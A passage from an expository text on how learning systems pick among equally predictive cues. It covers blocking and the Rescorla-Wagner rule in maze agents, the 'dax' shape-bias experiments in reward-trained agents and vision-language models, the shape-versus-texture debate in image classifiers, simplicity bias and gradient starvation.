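ΔV is the change in the strength of the association between one signal and the outcome. α and β are the learning rates for the signal and the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present. When the noise alone has raised ΣV to λ, the term in brackets is zero, so the light gains no strength.

Brown and Young note that their model strongly resembles this one. If we replace signals with features and λ with the target value, and ignore spillover, the two rules differ only by the factor p(1 − p), which changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. Blocking then corresponds to the weak learning about crosses after training on a red diamond. The agents' training records also fit this account. An agent's reward usually dropped when its goal changed and then recovered quickly, but sometimes it did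 not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already following. Such an agent made few mistakes, so further training had little to correct.

Blocking depends on the subtraction in the bracket. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares learning rules in linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. It proves that a plain Hebbian rule, which strengthens an association by the same amount on every pairing, produces no blocking. A rule that corrects the remaining error does produce it.

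Blocking was complete in Kamin's rats but only partial in the maze agents. Under the equation, this may be because a rat can hear the noise on its own, so the noise can reach the full strength λ. An agent sees red only as the colour of some shape, and the shape acquires some of the value. Kamin also found partial blocking when he stopped training on the first signal early.

The stronger influence of shape has a counterpart in animals called overshadowing, which Siegel and Allan (1996) describe in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. An animal that meets two new signals together learns mostly about the more noticeable one. In the worked example, cross overshadows red. Siegel and Allan also note that the Rescorla-Wagner equation is mathematically the same as the "delta rule" for training simple neural networks, and that Gluck and Bower used it in 1988 to reproduce people's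 mistakes in sorting imaginary patients into two diseases by their symptoms.

The equation also predicts that if an animal learns about two signals separately and then receives the usual reward after both together, each signal can lose strength, because the animal expects more reward than it gets. Rescorla confirmed this in an experiment that *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes. In the worked example, the red cross is worth 4.75 after both stages, which is above the target of 4. A third stage, with the red cross as the goal again, would lower the values of both red and cross even though the agent kept earning rewards for them. None of Brown and Young's agents had a third stage, so this prediction remains untested. I see some reason to doubt it, because the target comes from the model's bonus for unpredictability, and a real agent's reward sets no such limit.

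Blocking is also less dependable in animals than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Maes, Boddez and colleagues, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, reported 15 experiments that failed to produce it. Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that ten of the 15 had combined signals from the same sense, such as two sounds. According to newer theories, blocking is weaker with similar signals because animals tend to treat them as a single whole, so what they learned about one signal carries over less to the combination. Three other experiments were hard to interpret because even the comparison group barely responded to the test signal.

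This dispute bears on the maze model because the model simply adds a colour to a shape, and both are visual features of the same object. A learner that treated "red cross" as a unit would carry less over from red diamonds and show less blocking. The agents showed blocking, so they cannot have treated each combination as entirely separate, but they may have treated them as partly separate.

### Does the model need all its parts?

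To find out, Brown and Young fitted several simpler or altered versions. They measured each version's error by the KL divergence, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies and is zero for a perfect match. The table's middle column gives the error on training sequences that they held out of the fitting. The last column gives the error when they fitted the models to one-stage agents and then predicted the choices of two-stage agents.

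| Model | Held-out sequences | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, no spillover | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No spillover | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses the last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model did best on both tests. When Brown and Young fitted it to all the data, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear-cut pairs, or 79.03% when they left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The version that used only the last stage did much worse, which is further evidence that the first stage has a lasting effect.

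However, the version that ignores order did almost as well. On held-out sequences it did worse by 0.002, which is less than the margin of error. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture the effect properly.

The design of the experiment also makes order hard to detect. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common, and eight trained on the same goal twice. Ignoring spillover, order can matter in the model for only the other 40, and even for them the difference can be small. If the agent in the worked example learned about the red cross and the black cross at the same time, it would value cross at 3.43 and each colour at 0.57. Trained in sequence, it values cross at 3.75, red at 1 and black at 0.25. In both cases it chooses a cross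 of any colour over a red or black ring, so a test with those objects would not separate the two accounts, but a choice between a red ring and a black ring would. However, the order-free version fell further behind when Brown and Young fitted it to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents.

The comparison also gives reason to doubt that the values of features simply add. The version with no spillover had an error of 0.179, which fell to 0.164 when it was given a separate value for each pair of features. No version combined these pair values with spillover, so we don't know whether the full model would improve as much. Brown and Young also calculated the lowest error each kind of model could reach if it used each agent's actual choices instead of its training history. This was 0.125 with one value per feature and 0.092 with one value per object. Some of the difference comes from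 having more numbers to adjust, but some probably comes from agents that valued a combination of features more or less than the sum of its parts.

### One network, one maze, one seed

All these results come from one type of network, trained with one learning algorithm in one kind of maze. Brown and Young expect the preference for shape over colour to depend on the convolutional design, though the model could in principle fit other networks with different feature strengths. They also cite research in which much longer training changed how networks generalise, and suggest that feature strengths and traces of earlier goals might matter less after more than 3 million steps.

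Only one agent, with one random seed, was trained on each sequence of objects. Brown and Young argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents. The argument is weaker for individual cases, such as the agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training goals could differ sharply in their preferences, so one agent per sequence is not enough to tell whether a preference comes from the sequence or the random seed.

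The model also relies on a list of features that Brown and Young wrote in advance. They drew the objects themselves, so colours and shapes were the obvious entries. But the list omits two properties that agents seem to have used. Some yellow-line agents apparently followed brightness in a single colour channel, and Brown and Young's agents seem to have distinguished solid shapes from hollow ones. The spillover terms can partly make up for a missing feature by linking listed features that share it, but only after the researchers have tested agents on objects that reveal the link.

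## An agent that learns the word "dax" from reward

Brown and Young's agents learned to seek one object at a time. An agent that follows instructions has to learn a different goal for each word, and the words it already knows can affect how it interprets a new one. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues studied this effect in an agent that learned words from reward, using a test adapted from an experiment with children.

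### What children and adults call a dax

In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a wooden toy and called it a "dax", a made-up word. According to Scientific American, a researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and others matched its size and texture but not its shape. The researcher held up one toy and asked "is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax.

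Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all extended the word "dax" to toys of the same shape, whatever their texture or size, according to a grant summary on Grantome. This preference is called the shape bias. It counts as a bias because "dax" could equally have meant a wooden thing or a thing of a certain size. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues explain in *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation* that the experiment also had a version without names, in which participants said which objects were alike. This version tested whether the preference had to do with words, and the preference was weaker when the toys had no name.

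The study was too small by today's standards, as Kucker and colleagues acknowledge, but later research supports it. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a robust shape bias overall. Children don't always choose shape, though. Smith, Jones and Landau report that children attend to other properties, such as texture or colour, when the named object has eyes or isn't rigid.

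The 1988 study compared shape with size and material. Most of the network experiments below compare shape with colour, so a network's preference for shape in them is not necessarily the same as the children's.

### Learning words in a simulated room

The agent built by Hill and colleagues started each episode at one end of a small simulated room, with two rotating objects at the other end. It received one word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and an 84 × 84 pixel colour view of the room. It could move or turn in eight ways. It earned a reward of +10 for bumping into the object that matched the word and −10 for bumping into the other. If it reached neither object within 100 steps, it received 0.

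The words were arbitrary symbols, so the agent could tell a colour word from a shape word only by which objects earned the reward. A convolutional network processed the view, another component turned the word into a list of numbers, and a memory module combined the two over time. All the weights started out random, so the agent had to learn to see and walk as well as learn what the words meant. It eventually learned to go straight to the right object. In the fullest version it learned 56 words, including 40 for shapes and 10 for colours.

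For the dax test, the researchers added ambiguous words to the agent's vocabulary. "Dax" always referred to a black pencil, and no other training object was black or a pencil. The word could therefore refer to pencils, black things or only black pencils. The penalty for choosing the wrong object could not help the agent distinguish these categories, because the wrong object never shared the dax's colour or shape.

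In the test, Hill and colleagues gave the agent the word "dax" and a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. The agent had seen neither blue objects nor forks in training, so it had no other word for either. They scored each choice of the pencil as +10 and the fork as −10, did not let the agent learn from the result, and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes. If an agent always reaches one of the objects and chooses the pencil in a fraction p of episodes, its average is 10 × (2p − 1). An average of 0 means no preference, and −5 means the agent chose the fork three times out of four.

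### Three vocabularies

The researchers compared agents that had learned three different sets of words alongside the ambiguous ones.

| Shape words | Colour words | What the agent followed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Colour |
| 8 | 8 | Colour |
| 20 | 0 | Shape |

The first result is unsurprising, since none of that agent's other words had required it to pay attention to shape. The second is more informative, because eight words of each kind gave the agent equal practice with both features and it still took "dax" to mean something black. Only the agent with 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred the blue pencil.

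The third vocabulary has more shape words than the second and no colour words. Hill and colleagues report no results for 8 shape words alone, or for 20 shape words with 8 colour words. Their experiment therefore shows that a change of vocabulary can reverse the preference, but not whether the reversal requires many shape words, teaching only shape words, or both.

We also know little about how much individual agents varied. The researchers trained 16 copies with different settings and plotted the average of the best five. That average could hide unusual agents like those Ramanauskas and Şimşek found among their 512.

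### Why colour came first

Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favoured colour in the balanced condition because it has direct access to colour in each pixel. To recognise a shape, such as a pencil, the network has to combine information from many pixels, and do so from different distances and angles while the pencil rotates. If both features are equally useful for earning rewards, an agent can start earning them sooner by specialising in colour.

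This would also explain why the agent didn't go on to learn the shape of a dax. Colour would have overshadowed shape because the agent learned colour faster, as in Brown and Young's model.

The researchers found some evidence for this explanation when they modified the network so that each word could weight the stages of visual processing differently. Colour words drew mainly on the early stages, which are closest to the pixels, while shape words drew more on later ones.

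However, Brown and Young's maze agents tended to follow shape, even though they also had convolutional networks and learned from reward. The objects may explain the difference. A cross in the mazes was a flat symbol that always looked the same, so it was much easier to recognise than a rotating pencil. If this is right, rotating the maze objects should weaken those agents' preference for shape.

### Networks trained on photographs

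Ritter and colleagues had found a shape bias in networks that learned from labelled photographs instead of rewards. They tested Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Each test set had three pictures, showing a new object, one that matched it in shape and one that matched it in colour. In one set the new object was a silver tuning fork, and the choices were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo.

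The researchers ran each picture through the network and recorded the representation in the last layer before the output. They then gave the new object the name of whichever of the other two objects had the more similar representation. Shape bias is the share of sets in which the new object got the shape match's name, so 0.5 means no preference. Inception scored 0.68 on 50 sets made from photographs of objects used in experiments with children, and 0.97 on 30 sets of pictures found online.

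To see how much this depended on chance, Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies with different random seeds. Their shape bias on the laboratory objects averaged 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The copies were almost equally accurate at classifying photographs, and the small differences in accuracy did not predict the differences in bias. The bias also rose and fell considerably within a single training run.

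The researchers describe the variation between copies as large, but the standard deviation of 0.049 amounts to only two or three of the 50 sets of pictures. Those sets also contain only ten groups of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds. All 15 copies developed a shape bias, so the seed affected only its strength. In the yellow-line agents, the seed could reverse a preference.

Ritter and colleagues then used Inception as an encoder, a network that supplies representations to another learner. The second learner was itself trained to name objects from one example, but it kept the shape bias of the copy of Inception that supplied its input. A learner can therefore acquire a preference from its encoder before any training of its own.

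### The network or the words it learned?

Hill and colleagues argued that Inception's shape bias probably came from its training categories rather than its convolutional design. ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour, and their own convolutional agent preferred colour after balanced training. Ritter and colleagues had credited both the labels and the architecture, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much each contributes.

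Neither experiment can settle this alone. Ritter and colleagues used one set of labels and only convolutional networks. At the start of training, they measured an average shape bias of 0.448 on the laboratory objects and 0.593 on the pictures found online, so the strong preference for shape developed during training. But we can't tell from this whether another architecture would have developed it from the same photographs. Hill and colleagues varied the vocabulary but not the architecture, so they can show that vocabulary matters but can't rule out that architecture does too.

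Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, tested the effect of the labels more directly, with an experiment modelled on a 2002 study of 17-month-old children. In that study, an adult taught the children four made-up names for objects in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Objects with the same name had the same shape but very different colours and materials. By the end, these children extended other new names to objects of the same shape, while a control group did not.

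Feinman and Lake's first network received each object as a list of 60 binary digits instead of a picture. Shape, colour and texture had 20 digits each, so that no feature was harder to detect than another. Before training, the network had no preference among the features. When it had to match a new object to one of three others, it chose the shape match 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. The researchers then taught it names that depended only on shape. After 12 labelled examples, three from each of four categories, it had a strong shape bias and chose the shape match 80% of the time, even though the test objects had entirely new shapes, colours and textures.

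The second network was convolutional and received pictures of random polygons. The table shows how much training it needed to choose the named feature at least 70% of the time, a rate the researchers treat as a substantial bias.

| What the names depended on | Categories | Examples of each | Total pictures | Choices of the matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| Colour | 2 | 3 | 6 | 73% |

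The network and the kind of picture were the same in both rows, so the names must have determined which feature the network preferred. But the shape bias took eight times as many pictures as the colour bias. Feinman and Lake give much the same reason as Hill and colleagues: a network can identify a colour from a single pixel but has to learn how to represent a shape. Together, these two results suggest why equal numbers of shape and colour words did not produce an even split in the agent.

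The architecture may still have an effect. Feinman and Lake noticed that an untrained network already favoured shape when they drew textures in the ordinary colour channels, so they moved texture to a separate fourth channel. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found that another untrained convolutional network, ResNet-50, also strongly favoured shape in some tests. But its choices were close to chance when they used unfamiliar shapes and placed them at random positions in the picture. Training on ImageNet raised its preference for shape in that test.

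Names based on shape are enough to produce a shape bias in a network, but a network can also acquire one without learning any names. Tartaglini and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled pictures, and in several tests it preferred shape to texture more strongly than the version trained with labels. They suggest this may be because its training pictures included blurred and recoloured copies, which would make fine texture and colour less reliable cues.

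Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child can say predicts the shape bias better than the child's age does. This correlation doesn't establish that vocabulary causes the bias, since a child who attends to shape may learn nouns faster. The 2002 experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose which children learned the shape-based names.

The instructions an agent has already learned from reward may thus affect how it interprets a new one. Suppose the farm agent had learned "orange", "yellow" and "green" before being rewarded for fetching a "crop". If every crop in training were orange or yellow, it could reasonably treat "crop" as another colour word. An agent that had learned "barrel", "ladder" and "bucket" would be more likely to treat "crop" as a shape word, although crops don't share a shape either.

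### New words in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a network that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A researcher can teach it a new word in the prompt, without changing its weights or giving it a reward. Recent experiments with such models have therefore tested biases acquired in earlier training.

In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours. In one task, they showed a model a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked what to call a yellow cube. In another, they showed three objects of the same shape and colour with one name, then asked whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour. In a third, they used no names and asked which object in a group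 was the odd one out. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o generally favoured shape over colour, though the strength of the preference varied by model and task.

The researchers also replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "a red cube". If shape were at a disadvantage because it is harder to extract from pixels, descriptions should have strengthened the shape bias, since reading them takes no visual processing. Instead, they weakened it in both naming tasks. A likely reason is that these models had already learned to recognise shapes from a great many pictures, so they no longer had the difficulty that Hill and colleagues described for an untrained agent. The models also gave more weight to whichever feature the description mentioned first.

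When Claude and GPT-4o received descriptions in the yes-or-no task, they did not extend the name to objects that matched the original only in shape or only in colour. They behaved as if the word meant objects that matched in both. The agent in the simulated room could not have shown this clearly, because its test offered only a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned "black pencil" would have had to choose one of them or let the time run out.

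In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used more varied objects, including a cross between a boar and a toaster and things that resemble nothing real. They named an object, showed an altered version beside it, and asked five vision-language models and 30 people to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. The alterations grew stronger over as many as 20 steps. Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered both people's and models' ratings the most. Most models still gave ratings close to 7 after a colour change, but Molmo-2's ratings dropped below 5. The models also accepted many altered objects that people rejected.

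These ratings are weaker evidence of a preference for shape than the yellow cube is. Ten steps of deformation and ten steps of recolouring are not equal amounts of change, and no test object forced a choice between shape and colour. In addition, an image generator made the alterations, and when the researchers checked 100 of the more complex ones by hand, they judged 18% to be faulty.

In a separate test, Tür and colleagues gave familiar things made-up names, such as "blomwich" for a chair, and asked the models to name an altered picture. The models used the new names least often for familiar objects and most often for invented objects, and GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to go back to the ordinary word. Children similarly tend to resist a second name for something they can already name. The agent in the simulated room did not have this difficulty with the black pencil, because it had no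 word for it except "dax".

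## Shape and texture in image classifiers

The networks in this section learn from labels instead of rewards. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each name on a fixed list, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct name. If every cat in the training photographs has fur, whiskers and pointed ears, the label "cat" doesn't determine which of these cues the network uses, just as a reward wouldn't. Researchers have compared classifiers with many designs and training methods to see which cues they use when several would work. The results also matter for agents, because an agent that uses a trained classifier as its encoder can inherit the classifier's biases, as the second learner inherited Inception's shape bias.

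### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape suggests one category and texture another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat covered in elephant skin. The 1,280 pictures covered 16 categories, including cat, bottle and knife. The texture for animals was usually skin or fur. For manufactured things, it was often many copies of the same object, such as a wall of bottles.

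Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The researchers then calculated a score for each:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture did not count.

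| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet is the first version of Inception, the network family in which Ritter and colleagues found a shape bias. Their tests compared shape with colour rather than texture, so the two results are compatible.

The researchers suspected that the networks used texture because ImageNet rarely required anything else. They had evidence from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only process small windows of a picture and cannot relate distant parts. With windows of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The labels were therefore largely predictable without objects' overall shapes.

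To prevent networks from relying on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the small-window BagNet reached only 10% accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The same network design could therefore develop a strong bias toward either shape or texture, depending on its training pictures.

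### What else moves the score

Practical classifiers aren't trained only on imitation paintings, so Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for more ordinary influences on whether networks rely on shape or texture. They first tested whether shape is harder to learn, using images of large letters built out of small copies of another letter. They trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter.

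A more likely cause was augmentation, which means randomly altering training pictures so that a network sees more variety. The standard recipe crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8%, and enlarges it. A crop of a cat's flank shows the fur but not the cat's outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped every picture around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other alterations that make fine surface detail less reliable raised it further. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

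| Training of ResNet-50 | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network chose shape more often than texture, but it was also 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

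The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR trains a network without labels to give similar representations to differently altered copies of one picture. A SimCLR network had a shape bias of 37.0%, well above the standard score. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's advantage. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a network weigh parts of the picture by their content, made little difference. The attention network had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched convolutional network.

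Networks that rely mainly on texture still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape category of cue-conflict pictures from its last convolutional layer. Accuracy was 78% for shape, compared with 66% for texture. For ResNet-50, it was 66% for shape and 81% for texture. Guessing would give about 6%. An agent that used such a network as an encoder would therefore have both cues available, and its own rewards could still become associated with either.

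### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the conclusion itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raising three objections to the pictures and the procedure. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "bottle" to a wall of bottles might have recognised small bottle shapes. Style transfer spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

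Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the objection about backgrounds in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They scored 86 networks on a version of the test with no texture outside the object's outline. Shape scores rose substantially across the range of networks, although the shapes had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues also objected to forcing a choice between cues. A conflict shows which cue a network follows when cues disagree, and that may depend on how prominent each one is in the picture. To find out how much a network depends on a cue, they removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the accuracy that remained. A network can follow a cue in a conflict and still do well without it. Suppose a farm agent recognises pumpkins by colour in daylight and by outline at dusk. It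 would lose little reward if its camera switched to black and white, but it might still pick an orange cone over a white pumpkin.

The experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting a photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall layout but leaves large parts intact, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail and keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

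| | Overall layout disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed from images, but only 28% when the images were cut into small squares and shuffled. These results are hard to explain if the network identified objects mainly by texture, because a repeating pattern such as fur looks much the same after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depended on local shape, such as that of an ear or a wheel.

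The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the researchers' measurements show that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network's performance much more. Shuffling also creates false edges where squares meet. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and can add artefacts.

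Comparing people and networks within a column avoids the first problem, because both saw the same alterations. The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people from the 6 × 6 shuffle. It also lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost 2%. Even these results suggest that it depended on texture more than people do.

Modern training more than doubled the share of its accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle, from 28% to 62%, with no change of architecture. EfficientNet, by contrast, kept only 24%. When trained from scratch on medical images, ResNet-50 depended more on colour, and when trained from scratch on satellite images, it depended more on texture. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so relying on texture may simply be what the satellite labels reward.

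### What a ratio hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a different fault, in the formula for shape bias. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that names them in 80% and 20% of pictures has the same score, although it recognizes each cue ten times as often. The score can also rise only because a network has become worse at recognizing texture.

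In one example, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict how far a picture had been rotated, then trained a classifier on top. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a version trained on labels throughout. But it chose the shape in 14.2% of pictures, barely more than the other's 13.5%. Its shape bias was higher mostly because it chose the texture less often, in 29.8% of pictures compared with 48.2%. For the augmented networks in the earlier table, shape choices did rise with each added change, from 11.7% to 38.3%.

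Kim and colleagues also questioned the cue-conflict test's restricted list of answers. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the test counts only those in its own categories. With all labels allowed, the average convolutional network ranked the shape first in 4% of the pictures and the texture first in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and pictures.

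Their replacement uses 6,000 pictures that present shape or texture in as pure a form as they could manage. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and another ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. People agreed much more about what these pictures showed. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.80 for the new textures and 0.29 for the old ones. The new measure of how well a network uses shape is

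shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct name)

over all the shape pictures. A correct name in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, and in hundredth place 1/100. Texture sensitivity works in the same way, and dividing one by the sum of the two gives a preference. Because both sensitivities are reported alongside it, a reader can tell a network that uses both cues well from one that uses both badly.

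A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, close to an even split, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The tests also gave different results when Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several networks at lower and lower precision, which reduced accuracy. The measured preference for shape grew on the cue-conflict test, while sensitivity to both cues declined on the new pictures.

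The figure of 0.49 might have been different with other categories, because the researchers chose ones in which one cue is especially distinctive and which convolutional networks could recognise. The test also presents each cue alone, so it measures how well a network can use shape and texture separately. It doesn't show which cue would determine the network's answer if the two conflicted, which can be what matters for an agent that must choose between two objects.

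### What remains of the texture claim

People and standard ImageNet networks answer differently when shown a cat in elephant skin. None of the criticism overturns that observation, though the size of the gap depends on the pictures, the permitted answers and possibly the icons. The evidence is against the broader claim that convolutional networks favour texture by nature. Geirhos and colleagues rejected it in 2018 with their repainted photographs, and later experiments on augmentation and training recipes support their conclusion.

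"Texture" may also be too narrow a word for what the standard networks use. A patch of fur and the tip of an ear are both small, and a network can recognise either without information about how the rest of the animal is arranged. BagNets with windows of 33 × 33 pixels had the correct ImageNet label in their top five predictions 86% of the time. A preference for local evidence would explain both why ResNet-50 classified the image by its elephant skin and why it failed when its images were cut into small squares.

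### Why one cue wins

In ImageNet, the cues differ in how often they are visible and how well they predict the label. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) removed those differences to test whether networks would still favour some cues over others. The training images were simple coloured figures on a black background, and colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly.

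For example, class 1 might contain small red squares, class 2 medium-sized green triangles, and class 3 large blue ellipses. A network can classify all of these correctly using size, shape or colour alone. The researchers then tested the network on combinations that had not occurred in training. If it puts a small blue triangle in class 1, it is using size; class 2 would indicate shape, and class 3 colour. For each cue, they measured how often the network's answers agreed with that cue over all combinations. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% each for size and shape, since each of those cues agrees with colour a third of the time by chance.

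The researchers trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different starting weights. Colour scored near 100% in all three. The other cues scored at chance (33.3%) in the plain feed-forward network and the vision transformer. The small convolutional ResNet also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order. When they left colour out of the cues, size took its place.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how complicated a network must be to use each cue. They trained ResNets of different widths to sort the figures by one cue at a time, and recorded the smallest network for each cue that misclassified less than 1% of its training pictures.

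| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Colour needed about a fifteenth as many weights as shape, and the order matches the order of preference. The theory behind this concerns networks with randomly chosen weights. If K(f) is the length of the shortest description of a function f, the probability p(f) that random weights produce that function has an approximate upper limit:

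p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on the function. If a is 1, a function whose description is ten bits longer has a limit about 1,000 times lower. Simple functions therefore take up much more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to end at one of them.

That last step is an extrapolation, since training doesn't pick weights at random. The researchers tested it by disturbing the weights of networks that already followed one cue, then retraining them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had followed shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. However, shape was more stable than size in this test, which reverses their order in the table.

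A second mechanism explains why a network that has learned one cue may never learn the others properly. In a two-class problem with the usual training loss, the push that each example gives to the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the correct answer. At first p is about 0.5. Once colour alone brings it to 0.98, the push is 0.02, or 25 times weaker, and any learning about shape has to make do with that. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives this a formal definition. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and z₂ the trained network's response to the second. The first feature starves the second if

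dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

which means that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. The paper proves that this happens when the features differ in strength and occur in the same examples. The proof covers a simplified case, with two classes and a very wide network whose output is nearly linear in its weights.

A small experiment from the same work shows the effect. The two classes were two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly until a straight line just fitted between them, and the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard remedies did not help, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it stopped the network from becoming too confident based on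 the first feature.

Starvation resembles the blocking seen in the two-stage maze agents, except that both features are present from the start. A feature can starve another by being more frequent, as well as by being stronger. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, shows that when one feature is always present in a class and another only sometimes, the frequent feature slows learning about the rarer one. The farm agent sees orange more often than it sees the outline of a carrot, because the color is visible from across the field and the outline only from nearby.

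The two mechanisms could work together, with simplicity giving one cue an early lead and starvation keeping the others from catching up. They may also explain why the random seed had little effect in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments but a large effect in the yellow-line mazes. Colour was far simpler than shape, so every run favoured colour. The red and green channels were about equally simple ways to find a yellow line, at least on a black background, so the seed could decide which one the agent used. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

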